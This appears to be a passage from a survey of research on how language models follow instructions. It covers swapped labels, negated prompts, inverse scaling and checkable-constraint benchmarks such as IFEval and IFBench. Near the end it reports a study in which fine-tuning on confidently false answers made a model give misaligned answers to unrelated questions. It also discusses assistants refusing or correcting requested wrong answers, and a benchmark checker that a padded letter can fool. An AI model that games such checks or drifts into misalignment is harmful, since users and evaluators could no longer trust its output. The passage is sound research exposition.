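*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) takes another approach, in which the instruction itself assigns the answer words. A verbalizer is the rule that links each label to a word. For example, an instruction might tell the model to output "foo" if a film review is positive and "bar" if it is negative. The inputs contained no worked examples, so a model could learn the rule only from the instruction.

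Li and colleagues applied this to nine datasets with two labels each, covering sentiment, inference, paraphrase and subjectivity. They used three kinds of answer words:

- natural ones, such as "positive" for a positive review;
- neutral ones, such as "foo" or "lake";
- swapped ones, such as "negative" for a positive review.

Larger models generally did better with neutral words. Models of up to 30 billion parameters did worse with neutral words than with natural ones, but the gap almost disappeared for GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. This is some of the best evidence for the fourth step of the argument. Nothing about a positive review suggests the word "foo", so a model that reliably outputs it must be using the rule in the instruction.

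With swapped words, the effect of model size varied between models. Li and colleagues averaged scores over all the swapped pairs and found that Vicuna and the OpenAI models improved with size. OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, got worse between 1.3 billion and 30 billion parameters. Flan-T5's score fell and then partly recovered between 80 million and 11 billion parameters. Both OPT-IML and Flan-T5 scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that is good at the task but ignores the swap gets nearly every answer wrong, so a larger, more capable model can score lower than a small one.

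The hardest version swapped the datasets' original label names, such as "entailment" and "contradiction". ChatGPT and GPT-4 had these average accuracies:

| Model | Original names | Swapped names | Swapped names, four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.4 | 58.4 | 88.4 |

When the label names were swapped, the models' scores averaged near 50% because they obeyed the instruction on some datasets and disregarded it on others. Li and colleagues describe these scores as similar to random guessing, but the models were not guessing. On film reviews, GPT-4 lost only 5 points after the swap, and ChatGPT gained 1. On SICK, an inference dataset, GPT-4 lost 99 points and ChatGPT lost 96. To go from almost entirely right to almost entirely wrong, a model must judge nearly every pair of sentences correctly and then give the usual label instead of the swapped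 one.

GPT-4 could apply the swapped rule when given four examples of it, so it had the ability. Asking the models to think step by step also improved their results on inference greatly, though GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points below its average with the original names. These 2023 figures probably understate what today's leading models can do, since those models often reason at length before they answer.

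### Reversed labels in worked examples

Models can also be given a rule through worked examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels of the examples in the input, 16 for each label, and checked whether models reversed their own answers. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to 0%.

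When the labels were reversed, small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the reversed labels. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance.

Google's PaLM allows a cleaner comparison, because Flan-PaLM is the same base model after instruction tuning. With fully reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Instruction tuning made the model less likely to follow examples that contradicted the ordinary meaning of a label. It also made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. These effects are compatible because the tuned model is better at picking up a rule from examples, but it was also trained on data in which "positive" always meant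 positive.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to undo this side effect in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. The model could learn what a symbol stood for only from the worked examples. They then tested it on eleven other datasets, using symbols it had not seen. Each input contained four worked examples per label, and some also included an instruction.

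| Size of Flan-PaLM | Before: no instruction | Before: instruction | After: no instruction | After: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 44.2 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 58.2 |
| 62 billion | 50.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 71.4 |
| 540 billion | 58.1 | 70.7 | 63.6 | 80.0 |

Random guessing would score 42.4%. Before symbol tuning, an instruction did not help the smallest model but added 6.5 points for the middle one and 12.6 for the largest. After symbol tuning, it added 5.4, 11.1 and 16.4 points. Because the labels here give no information about the task, these differences measure fairly directly how much the models gained from a description of it. Surprisingly, the gains grew after training on data without instructions. Perhaps a model that can no longer rely on familiar labels makes more use of the rest of the input.

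Symbol tuning also raised accuracy on reversed labels by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points for the three sizes, although the training data contained no reversed labels. These gains brought the average from far below chance to only about chance. With ordinary labels and an instruction, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's score from 63.9% to 57.6% but raised the larger models' scores by a point or two.

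Small models released since then still have trouble with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of short film reviews correctly. With eight reversed examples, it gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the reversed one 52.6% of the time. On inference tasks, no more than 27% of its answers matched the altered labels. The paper's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is true by definition, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the altered one, and no answer can match both.

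Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot learn reversed meanings from a few examples, but the trend in the data suggests that more examples might have completed the switch. One reversed example lowered the Llama model's sentiment score by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model adopted reversed labels for financial sentiment, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned reversed labels on tasks about the content of a supplied text. A label's ordinary meaning seems to act as a strong starting assumption that enough examples can overcome.

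### Training a model to guess the instruction

If ordinary training lets a model neglect the instruction, one remedy is to train the model to predict the instruction. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this with a T5 model in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, giving it the input and the answer. At test time, they tried each permitted answer and chose the one that made the actual instruction most probable.

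Bayes' rule connects this to the usual method. For an instruction I, material x and possible answer a,

P(a | I, x) ∝ P(I | x, a) · P(a | x).

An ordinary model estimates the left-hand side directly. Ye and colleagues assume that, without an instruction, every permitted answer is equally likely. The last factor is then the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest P(I | x, a).

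In practice, the model at first learned to produce the instruction whether or not the answer was right. It had found a shortcut of its own, since the material alone often reveals which dataset an example comes from. Ye and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss. For a randomly chosen wrong answer a′, it penalises the model for giving the instruction a high probability:

−Σ log(1 − P(token of I | x, a′, earlier tokens of I)).

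The models trained by Flipped Learning had 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and were trained on 20 datasets, about half as many as T0. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the larger model averaged 55.2%, compared with 46.8% for T0. Part of this difference could come from other changes in the training set-up, so a better comparison is between two 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. The one trained by Flipped Learning averaged 48.6%, and the one trained in the ordinary way averaged 43.8%. On RTE, however, the larger flipped model scored 72.2, below T0's 80.9.

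The biggest gains over T0 came with unfamiliar answer words. When Ye and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with pairs such as "agree" and "disagree", their 11-billion-parameter model beat T0 by up to 20 points in F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. This agrees with Webson and Pavlick's finding that models trained in the ordinary way depend on particular answer words. A model that receives the answer as part of its input never has to produce it, so it has less opportunity to develop that dependence. The result is better evidence about answer words than about instructions, because a model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without distinguishing one instruction from another.

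### Instructions inside the model

All of these experiments infer what a model uses from what it outputs. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for a trace of the instruction inside the model. They worked mainly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Their method concerns attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. It has four steps:

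1. Give the model an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by a country. Keep the cases it gets right and record the average output of every attention head.
2. Replace the instruction with a text that says nothing about the task. Insert the recorded output of one head at a time, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
3. Take the 20 heads with the largest effect and add up their recorded outputs. The sum is a list of numbers called a function vector.
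4. Give the model a new country with no instruction, and add the vector to its internal state about a third of the way through its layers.

In the best models, adding the vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. A vector that carried only the format of the answer would not make a model answer "Cairo" when given "Egypt", so the instruction must have produced something inside the model that specifies the task. The replacement texts in step 2 included instructions for other tasks, so the method probably did not pick out heads that respond to instructions in general. The vectors were much more effective in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

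Davidson and colleagues also extracted vectors from worked examples of the same tasks. In the 3-billion-parameter models, only 7 of the 20 most important heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples, and in the 8-billion-parameter models only 4 were. Instructions and examples seem to work through partly different mechanisms. This could explain why the two often work better together, and why a model such as GPT-4 could fail to follow a swapped rule stated in words but follow it once given four examples. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either alone, though for some models adding the same vector twice did about as well.

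The instructions in this experiment were all sensible, and the researchers built the vectors from those that worked best. The vector for capitals might form mainly in response to the words "country" and "capital", however the rest of the sentence connects them. A harder test of whether a model uses the meaning of the whole instruction would be to keep such key words but reverse the request, for instance by adding "not".

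## Instructions that ask for the wrong or opposite answer

Changing one word can reverse an instruction while leaving the rest of the input the same. For the same question and list of options, no answer can satisfy both "Choose the correct option" and "Choose the incorrect option." A model that relies on the format of the input or on a few familiar key words will pick the same option both times, so one of its answers will be wrong.

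A negated instruction asks for what the original instruction ruled out, such as an incorrect answer. These requests can be useful, for example to a teacher who needs wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz. When a model fails to follow a negated instruction, it typically gives the same answer it would give to the original one.

### Nine prompts and their negations

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, negated PromptSource prompts for nine datasets by hand. For COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the original prompt is "Complete the sentence with the appropriate ending" and the negated one is "Complete the sentence with an inappropriate ending." Suppose the sentence is "The glass fell off the table, so" and the endings are "it broke" and "it melted". A model that follows its instructions should choose "it broke" after the original prompt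 and "it melted" after the negated one.

Three of the datasets test commonsense reasoning (COPA, PIQA and ARC-Easy), three test text completion (HellaSwag, StoryCloze and LAMBADA), and three contain factual questions (WebQuestions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions). Jang and colleagues drew 300 examples from each dataset and ran every example with both prompts. The models always chose among listed options. When there were more than two options, any incorrect option counted as right for the negated prompt.

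The experiment covered four groups of models:

- base models, namely Meta's OPT in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and GPT-3 in four sizes;
- models tuned to follow instructions, namely T0 in two sizes and InstructGPT in four;
- the 66-billion-parameter OPT and the largest GPT-3 with worked examples in the input;
- OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on as many as 10,000 negated examples per task.

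Larger base models did better with the original prompts but showed inverse scaling with the negated ones, meaning that their scores fell as size increased. The average of the two scores stayed at about 50% on every task. T0 and InstructGPT handled negation slightly better than the base models, but they also got worse with size. In the comparison with people, the only method that clearly beat an average of 50% was the largest GPT-3 with worked examples, on factual questions.

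The human scores came from three 13-year-olds, who answered 100 questions from each of three datasets (COPA, LAMBADA and Natural Questions), half with the original prompt and half with the negated one. The best method averaged 31.3 percentage points lower than they did. Three children are a small sample, but the choice of participants is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The scores on factual questions may slightly understate how well the models follow instructions to answer incorrectly. These datasets don't come with wrong options, so Jang and colleagues paired each correct answer with an answer taken from elsewhere in the dataset. Asked for an incorrect answer to "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", a model might give the highest probability to "Michelangelo", which is a sensible reply. But if the only options are "Leonardo da Vinci" and "1958", the same model may still rank Leonardo above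 the date. This can't explain the results for COPA or StoryCloze, which have wrong endings written for each sentence or story.

The InstructGPT models that Jang and colleagues tested were probably trained by supervised fine-tuning, rather than the RLHF that Ouyang and colleagues used. Jang and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial service and don't name the versions they tested. According to OpenAI's documentation of the time, most of the instruction-following models on offer, including text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were trained by a method called FeedME. This was supervised fine-tuning on responses written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, also describe FeedME as fine-tuning on highly rated model outputs. The experiment is therefore probably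 evidence about supervised instruction tuning, and it doesn't show whether RLHF would have helped.

### What an average of 50% means

Let a be the share of questions that a model gets right with the original prompt. Suppose the model ignores the negation and picks the same option with both prompts. Every answer that was right then becomes wrong, and every answer that was wrong becomes right, so the score with the negated prompt is 1 − a. The average is

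(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever the value of a. The score with the negated prompt also has to fall as a rises. A larger model can therefore lose points on negated prompts just by getting better at the ordinary task, as could also happen with swapped answer words.

An average of 50% is consistent with other kinds of behaviour too, as these invented scores show.

| Behaviour | Original prompt | Negated prompt | Average |
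|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two options | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Guesses among four options | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Is good at the task but ignores the negation | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Picks a wrong option whatever the prompt | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Is good at the task and follows both prompts | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The average alone doesn't distinguish the first four rows, so readers need both scores. Jang and colleagues plot the two scores separately, and for GPT-3 and OPT the gap between them widens as the models grow. Large models were therefore mostly giving the default answer to both prompts, not guessing.

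Negated requests are rare in pretraining text, and larger models predict that text better, so Jang and colleagues also conjecture that larger models may find it harder to reverse an answer because of a single rare word. The models may treat the word as something like a grammatical error. The researchers say this needs testing. The conjecture could be true, but the falling scores are not evidence for it, because models that ignored the negation equally at every size would produce the same curves.

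Fine-tuning on negated prompts raised scores on those prompts but lowered scores on the original ones, and the average stayed near 50%. Jang and colleagues call this a "zero-sum game". It probably happened because the training data contained only negated prompts. If every example rewards a wrong option, a model can learn to pick wrong options without using the prompt at all (the fourth row of the table). After fine-tuning, the model ignored the word "correct", just as it had ignored "incorrect" before.

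A mixture of original and negated prompts would better test whether training can fix the problem, because the right answer would then depend on the instruction. Natural Instructions contained such a mixture, since a few of its tasks called for an incorrect answer.

### Whether larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. It received 99 submissions and gave prizes to eleven. One of the winners, NeQA, consists of 300 multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA with "not" inserted after "is". For example, a model has to say what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". People hired to check the questions agreed with the intended answers 98% of the time.

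Small models scored about 50% on NeQA, the same as guessing. Many larger ones scored lower, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models in the contest. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. The smallest models can do neither task. Somewhat larger models learn that a beagle is a dog but miss the negation, so they confidently choose "dog".

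McKenzie and colleagues also point out that anyone could easily produce inverse scaling by cheating. A set of true-or-false questions with switched labels would almost certainly show it, so they had people check every winning task. NeQA's labels are effectively switched if a model misses the word "not".

The explanation also allows scores to recover once a model is large enough to handle the negation. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, looked for this in Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, including NeQA, scores fell and then rose again with size, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. An earlier version of the paper did not show the recovery on NeQA because two scores were accidentally swapped.

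The researchers also tried adding one worked example to the input, first with only its answer and then with the reasoning that led to it. The table gives the percentage of NeQA questions that each PaLM model got right.

| Input | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| One worked example | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
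| The same example with its reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

With the question only, the recovery was modest, and the largest model still scored below chance and slightly below the smallest. The reasoning made much more difference than the example did, and it removed the dip altogether. A model that writes out its reasoning can first write that a beagle is a dog and then use that to rule out "dog". Without this step, it has to choose immediately, and the association between beagles and dogs favours the wrong option.

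Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain when the curve turns. They split the problem into answering the ordinary question and noticing that the question is negated. Let a be the accuracy on ordinary questions, and let s be the probability that the model treats a negated question differently from the original. With two options, the expected score on negated questions is

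a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s).

The first term covers cases where the model has the ordinary answer right and reverses it. The second covers cases where the model has the ordinary answer wrong and fails to reverse it, so it is right by luck. If s = 0, the formula gives 1 − a, as in the argument about Jang and colleagues' results.

The formula equals (1 − s) + a(2s − 1), so better knowledge lowers the score when s is below one half and raises it when s is above. For example, if s is 0.2, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the score from 44% to 26%. If s then rises to 0.9, the score rises to 82%. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary questions grows fairly steadily with model size, whereas the ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones stays near chance for a while and then jumps. Together, these trends make the score fall and then rise as models grow, which gives a U-shaped curve.

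They tested several families of models on an enlarged version of NeQA. Here are some of the scores for GPT-3 and OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models.

| Input | GPT-3 (largest) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33 | 31 | 56 | 71 |
| Worked examples | 22 | 9 | 79 | 80 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 65 | 89 | 98 | 98 |

Each score is based on 100 questions, so small differences mean little. To make the trends easier to see, the researchers drew these questions from a subset whose original versions larger models answer better than smaller ones. The scores are therefore not typical of negated questions in general.

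With examples in the input, text-davinci-001 scored 9%, far worse than without them, even though the examples were themselves negated questions with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that models learn more about the format from worked examples than about how the answer depends on the question. If so, the examples may have made this model give its default answer more consistently.

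The recovery in these models isn't purely an effect of size, because their training differed too. OpenAI counted text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5, a later generation than text-davinci-001. The table shows that instruction tuning was not sufficient, since text-davinci-001 did no better than GPT-3 when given only the question. Other research was more favourable to instruction tuning. Truong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, among others, on six sets of negation problems. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), they found that scores stayed flat or fell with size and that only instruction tuning helped.

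Training on negation may matter as much as model size. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of different sizes on film reviews, each followed by a sentence about whether the review suggests the film is good or bad. Some of these sentences contained "does not suggest" instead of "does suggest". They then had the models complete negated sentences about other reviews. When one training sentence in 10,000 was negated, larger models did worse. At one in 1,000, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and at one in 100, larger models did better. Training for three passes over the data instead of one had a similar effect to adding more negated sentences.

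This supports Jang and colleagues' suspicion that the rarity of negation in the training data is part of the problem. They thought the problem would be hard to solve because nobody can balance positive and negative text in a pretraining corpus, but in the GPT-2 experiment, 1% was enough. The negation in that experiment always took the same form, so a model that has to handle "not", "inappropriate" and "anything but" would presumably need more.

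Inverse scaling on negation was therefore real but temporary. It appeared in models that could give the usual answer but could not yet give a different one when the negation required it.

### Wrong options, opposite labels and doubled numbers

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, published in July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 on three altered instructions, using three datasets for each. The models had to choose an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, give the opposite label for texts with positive or negative sentiment, and return twice the correct answer to arithmetic problems.

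A low score for the default answer can mean that a model followed the altered instruction or that it couldn't do the task in the first place. The researchers therefore count only questions that the model gets right with the ordinary instruction. Their failure rate is

The ratio is the number of questions on which the model gives the correct answer under both instructions, divided by the number on which it gives the correct answer under the ordinary instruction.

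Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked for the right answer, and still gives the right answer to 60 of those 80 when asked for a wrong one. Its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%. The rate would be 0% if the model always gave a wrong answer when asked for one, and about 25% if it responded to that request by guessing among four options.

The table gives failure rates in per cent for four of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of the instruction. RACE-M has reading questions from middle-school English exams, ARC-Challenge is the harder part of ARC, and MultiArith contains short arithmetic problems.

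| Dataset and altered task | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-M, incorrect option | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, incorrect option | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, opposite label | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| MultiArith, doubled answer | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The smallest Qwen model could answer many of the questions, but the instruction hardly changed its choices. On RACE-M, it picked the correct option 70.2% of the time when told to answer correctly and 69.0% when told to answer incorrectly. For the largest model, the figures were 95.0% and 4.3%. Unlike GPT-3, the largest Qwen model could both do the task and reverse it, without worked examples or written reasoning.

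On all three multiple-choice datasets, however, the 2-billion-parameter model failed more often than the smallest one. This resembles the downward part of the U in the older experiments, although the smallest model's figures vary a good deal with the wording on two of the datasets.

Farajidizaji and Raina point out another exception, on MultiArith. The largest model solved 97.0% of these problems when asked for the ordinary answer, more than any other size. But when asked to double the answer, it returned the original number for 17.7% of the problems it could solve, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Farajidizaji and Raina don't explain why. MultiArith has only 180 problems, and the smallest model solved only 8.7% of them, so its rate is based on very few problems.

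The failure rate is also a lenient measure for arithmetic, because it counts a failure only when the model returns the original number. If the correct answer is 12 and the model returns 30 instead of 24, the rate doesn't include the mistake. Low rates on these datasets therefore show that the models abandoned the default answer, but don't show that they doubled it correctly. Multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, because any option except the correct one satisfies the request.

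Wording had a very large effect on medium-sized models. The clearest case is the 9-billion-parameter model, when it was asked to give the opposite sentiment for sentences from financial news. Its failure rate averaged 57.3% over the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. Three percentages can have that mean and spread only if one is below 7% and the other two are above 65%. The model must have followed one wording almost every time and failed on the other two most of the time, although all three asked for the same thing in plain English.

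These findings are limited because the models all come from one family and each task had only one kind of alteration. The researchers also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and for multiple-choice and sentiment questions they took the most probable permitted answer at the first token. One version of the instructions told the model to determine the correct option carefully and then select a different one, but the model had no room to write down the correct option first. PaLM's results on NeQA suggest that written reasoning would have helped, at least in the larger models. The high failure rates therefore apply to small models that answer immediately, which is how people often run them to save time and memory.

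### Changing a correct answer

A model that can reason before answering may still fail to apply a change to its answer. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *KCIF* on 19 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They took questions from five existing datasets, including BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande, and added an instruction to each. Some instructions changed the correct answer, for instance by adding one to it if it was a number, writing it in capitals or spelling it backwards. Others applied to the wrong options, for instance by sorting only those. The models had to reason before giving a final answer, which had to match the expected text exactly.

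Every model scored lower with the added instructions. GPT-4o scored 81% when it only had to give the letter of the correct option, and it lost an average of 36% of that score when the instructions were added. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 41%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost 82%. Size helped even among models with similar knowledge. Qwen2.5 scored 75% with 14 billion parameters and 81% with 72 billion on the plain questions, but the smaller model lost 53% of its score and the larger one lost 37%.

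Murthy and colleagues also tried to determine what caused each error. If the correct answer is 12 and the instruction is to add one to it, a reply of "12" means that the model knew the answer but didn't change it. If 15 was one of the wrong options, a reply of "16" means that the model followed the instruction but chose the wrong option. A program could sort about 80% of the errors this way. The strongest models made fewer knowledge errors but still made many errors in following the instruction.

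Some of these errors occur because the instruction is hard to carry out, not because the model falls back on a default answer. Language models process text in tokens, not letters, so spelling a phrase backwards is difficult even for a model that is good at following instructions. Irrelevant instructions also hurt performance. A rule about numerical answers should make no difference to a question whose answer is a word, but the strongest models lost 10 to 15% on such questions. Some of the overall drop therefore comes from having an extra instruction in the input, whatever its content.

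Adding one to a number is the cleanest comparison with the doubling task because the arithmetic is trivial, yet it still lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 percentage points. GPT-4o was one of the best models available in 2024, and being allowed to reason did not prevent the drop. Current models are much stronger, so the figure is not an estimate of how they would do.

### Why models fall back on the default answer

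A wrong response to a negated instruction can have at least three causes. The model may misinterpret the negation, detect it but still give its default answer, or refuse to state something false. All three can produce the same output, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Models still often miss a negation when it is a small word inside a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues found that recent models, both open and commercial, repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of cases when a question was negated, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The largest Qwen model got near-perfect results on ARC-Challenge, but Farajidizaji and Raina opened their prompts with a whole sentence asking for an incorrect answer, which is probably harder to miss than a "not" in the middle of a familiar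 question.

Even so, a model that repeats its answer may still be affected by the negation. Suppose a model makes "Madrid" a hundred times as probable as "Paris" when asked for the capital of Spain, but only three times as probable when asked for a city that isn't the capital. The negation has greatly reduced the odds of "Madrid", but "Madrid" is still the more probable answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in most of the models tested. They were almost always right on the positive prompts and much worse on the negated ones, yet negation consistently shifted their probabilities in the right direction.

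Zhang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their figures also suggest that text-davinci-002 could recognise a negation and still not act on it. When given the question alone, the model could tell negated questions from ordinary ones 95% of the time. They convert this accuracy to s by measuring how far it lies between 50%, the score expected from guessing, and 100%, so s is 0.9. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions was 94%. From these values, their formula predicts a score of about 85% on negated questions, but the model scored only 56%. Zhang and colleagues meant the formula to explain trends, not to predict exact scores, but the difference is large.

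That is a failure to override the default answer, and it can occur without any negation. When told to return twice the answer, the smallest Qwen model returned the original number in about 60% of the cases it could solve on each of the three arithmetic datasets. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes a similar distinction for instructions that forbid an output. The models it tested made the forbidden output less probable, a sign that they had processed the instruction, but did not always suppress it enough to comply.

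Models are trained mostly to give default answers and get little practice at departing from them. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark that includes requests for deliberately wrong answers, notes that such requests are rare in post-training data, as they are in P3.

Further training could help if it preserves performance on the ordinary task. Yoon and colleagues propose a training objective that requires a larger shift under negation when the model was more confident in its original answer, since a strongly preferred answer is harder to change. With this objective, the model repeated its original answer less often under negation, and its general abilities suffered less than with standard fine-tuning.

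A model may also fail because it is reluctant to state falsehoods, even if it understands the request and could carry it out. Developers train assistants to be truthful, and an assistant asked for a wrong answer may refuse, add a correction or give the right answer anyway. If a tester only compares the probabilities of listed options, a refusal can't appear in the results. Choosing the letter of a wrong option when told to is also not much of an assertion, which may be one reason the largest Qwen model did it so readily. Reluctance can't explain the failures at doubling, because a model that gives twice the correct answer on request isn't stating a falsehood.

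Researchers have to let a model write its own reply to see whether it is declining to follow an instruction. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had a model write wrong answers to trivia questions for use as training data. They told the model that a true answer counted as a failure and prohibited notes, disclaimers, hedges and corrections. Another model then checked the replies and kept only those that gave a wrong answer confidently, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. Researchers testing negated instructions could sort replies in the same way and count the rejected ones by type. A refusal or correction would suggest that the model was reluctant, while a plain right answer would more likely mean that it misread the instruction or failed to override its usual answer.

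The same experiment gives a reason for caution about training models to give wrong answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the request for a wrong answer from the data before fine-tuning, so the model saw ordinary questions followed by false answers. Afterwards it also behaved badly on unrelated questions. When the training questions were about mathematics, a classifier judged 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned after training on mildly wrong answers, and more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. Someone teaching a model to follow negated instructions would leave the request in the data, but whether that would prevent the harm in this setting is untested.

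Models can also mishandle negations in the documents they are trained on, a problem Mayne and colleagues (2026) call "Negation Neglect". According to *Your Safety Fine-Tuning Data May Be Teaching the Wrong Lessons*, a model fine-tuned on documents that explicitly labelled made-up claims as false treated the claims as true 88.6% of the time, compared with 15.3% when the documents were in its input instead. This problem is separate from failing to follow negated instructions because it concerns what a model learns from a text, not how it responds to a request.

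## Unfamiliar constraints and instructions that go against habit

People often add requirements to a request, such as a word limit, a banned word or no bullet points. A model that gives its usual answer can get the content right but still break these requirements, as InstructGPT did when a prompt combined several constraints. Newer benchmarks measure this more precisely, some with constraints that a program can check and others with instructions that conflict with habits models pick up in training.

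### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. Zhou and colleagues used a program to check responses because human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a language model acting as judge may be biased or make mistakes.

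Suppose the tenant with the disputed deposit wants a letter of more than 400 words that mentions "deposit" at least three times. The program counts the words and the mentions, and passes the letter if both counts are high enough. The program doesn't check whether the letter is firm or makes sense, so the word "deposit" typed 401 times would also pass. IFEval also has a looser score, for which the program first removes things like the opening line, so that a model doesn't fail for starting with "Here is your letter".

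By 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that the scores were high because the models had been trained on these 25 types of constraint. Developers often generate training data for following constraints. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes adding constraints from IFEval's list to machine-written instructions. A model trained this way has already seen the types of constraint in IFEval's prompts, even though the requests are new.

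### IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraints that are not in IFEval. They collected ideas from users of language models, wrote others themselves, and kept those that a program could check. They attached most of the constraints to unreleased messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had people check that each constraint suited its request. Some of the constraints are:

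- use only words whose length is a prime number;
- begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet;
- write two statements for every question;
- put an emoji at the end of every sentence.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on IFBench, compared with 82.4% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints, meaning they learned those constraints without learning to handle others.

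The drop alone doesn't establish this, because many of the new constraints are also harder. Most people would struggle to write a paragraph using only words with a prime number of letters, even if they wanted to.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the test the same and changing only the numbers in the training constraints. For example, one model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range that included the tested one did about as well as the latter, and often better. How well a model follows a familiar constraint can therefore depend on whether its training covered the particular values tested.

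### Training on checkable constraints

Programs like these can also supply verifiable rewards for reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues used them to train an earlier version of Tülu 3 on IFEval's 25 constraints and 29 new ones, and kept IFBench's constraints for testing.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality of answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
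| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |

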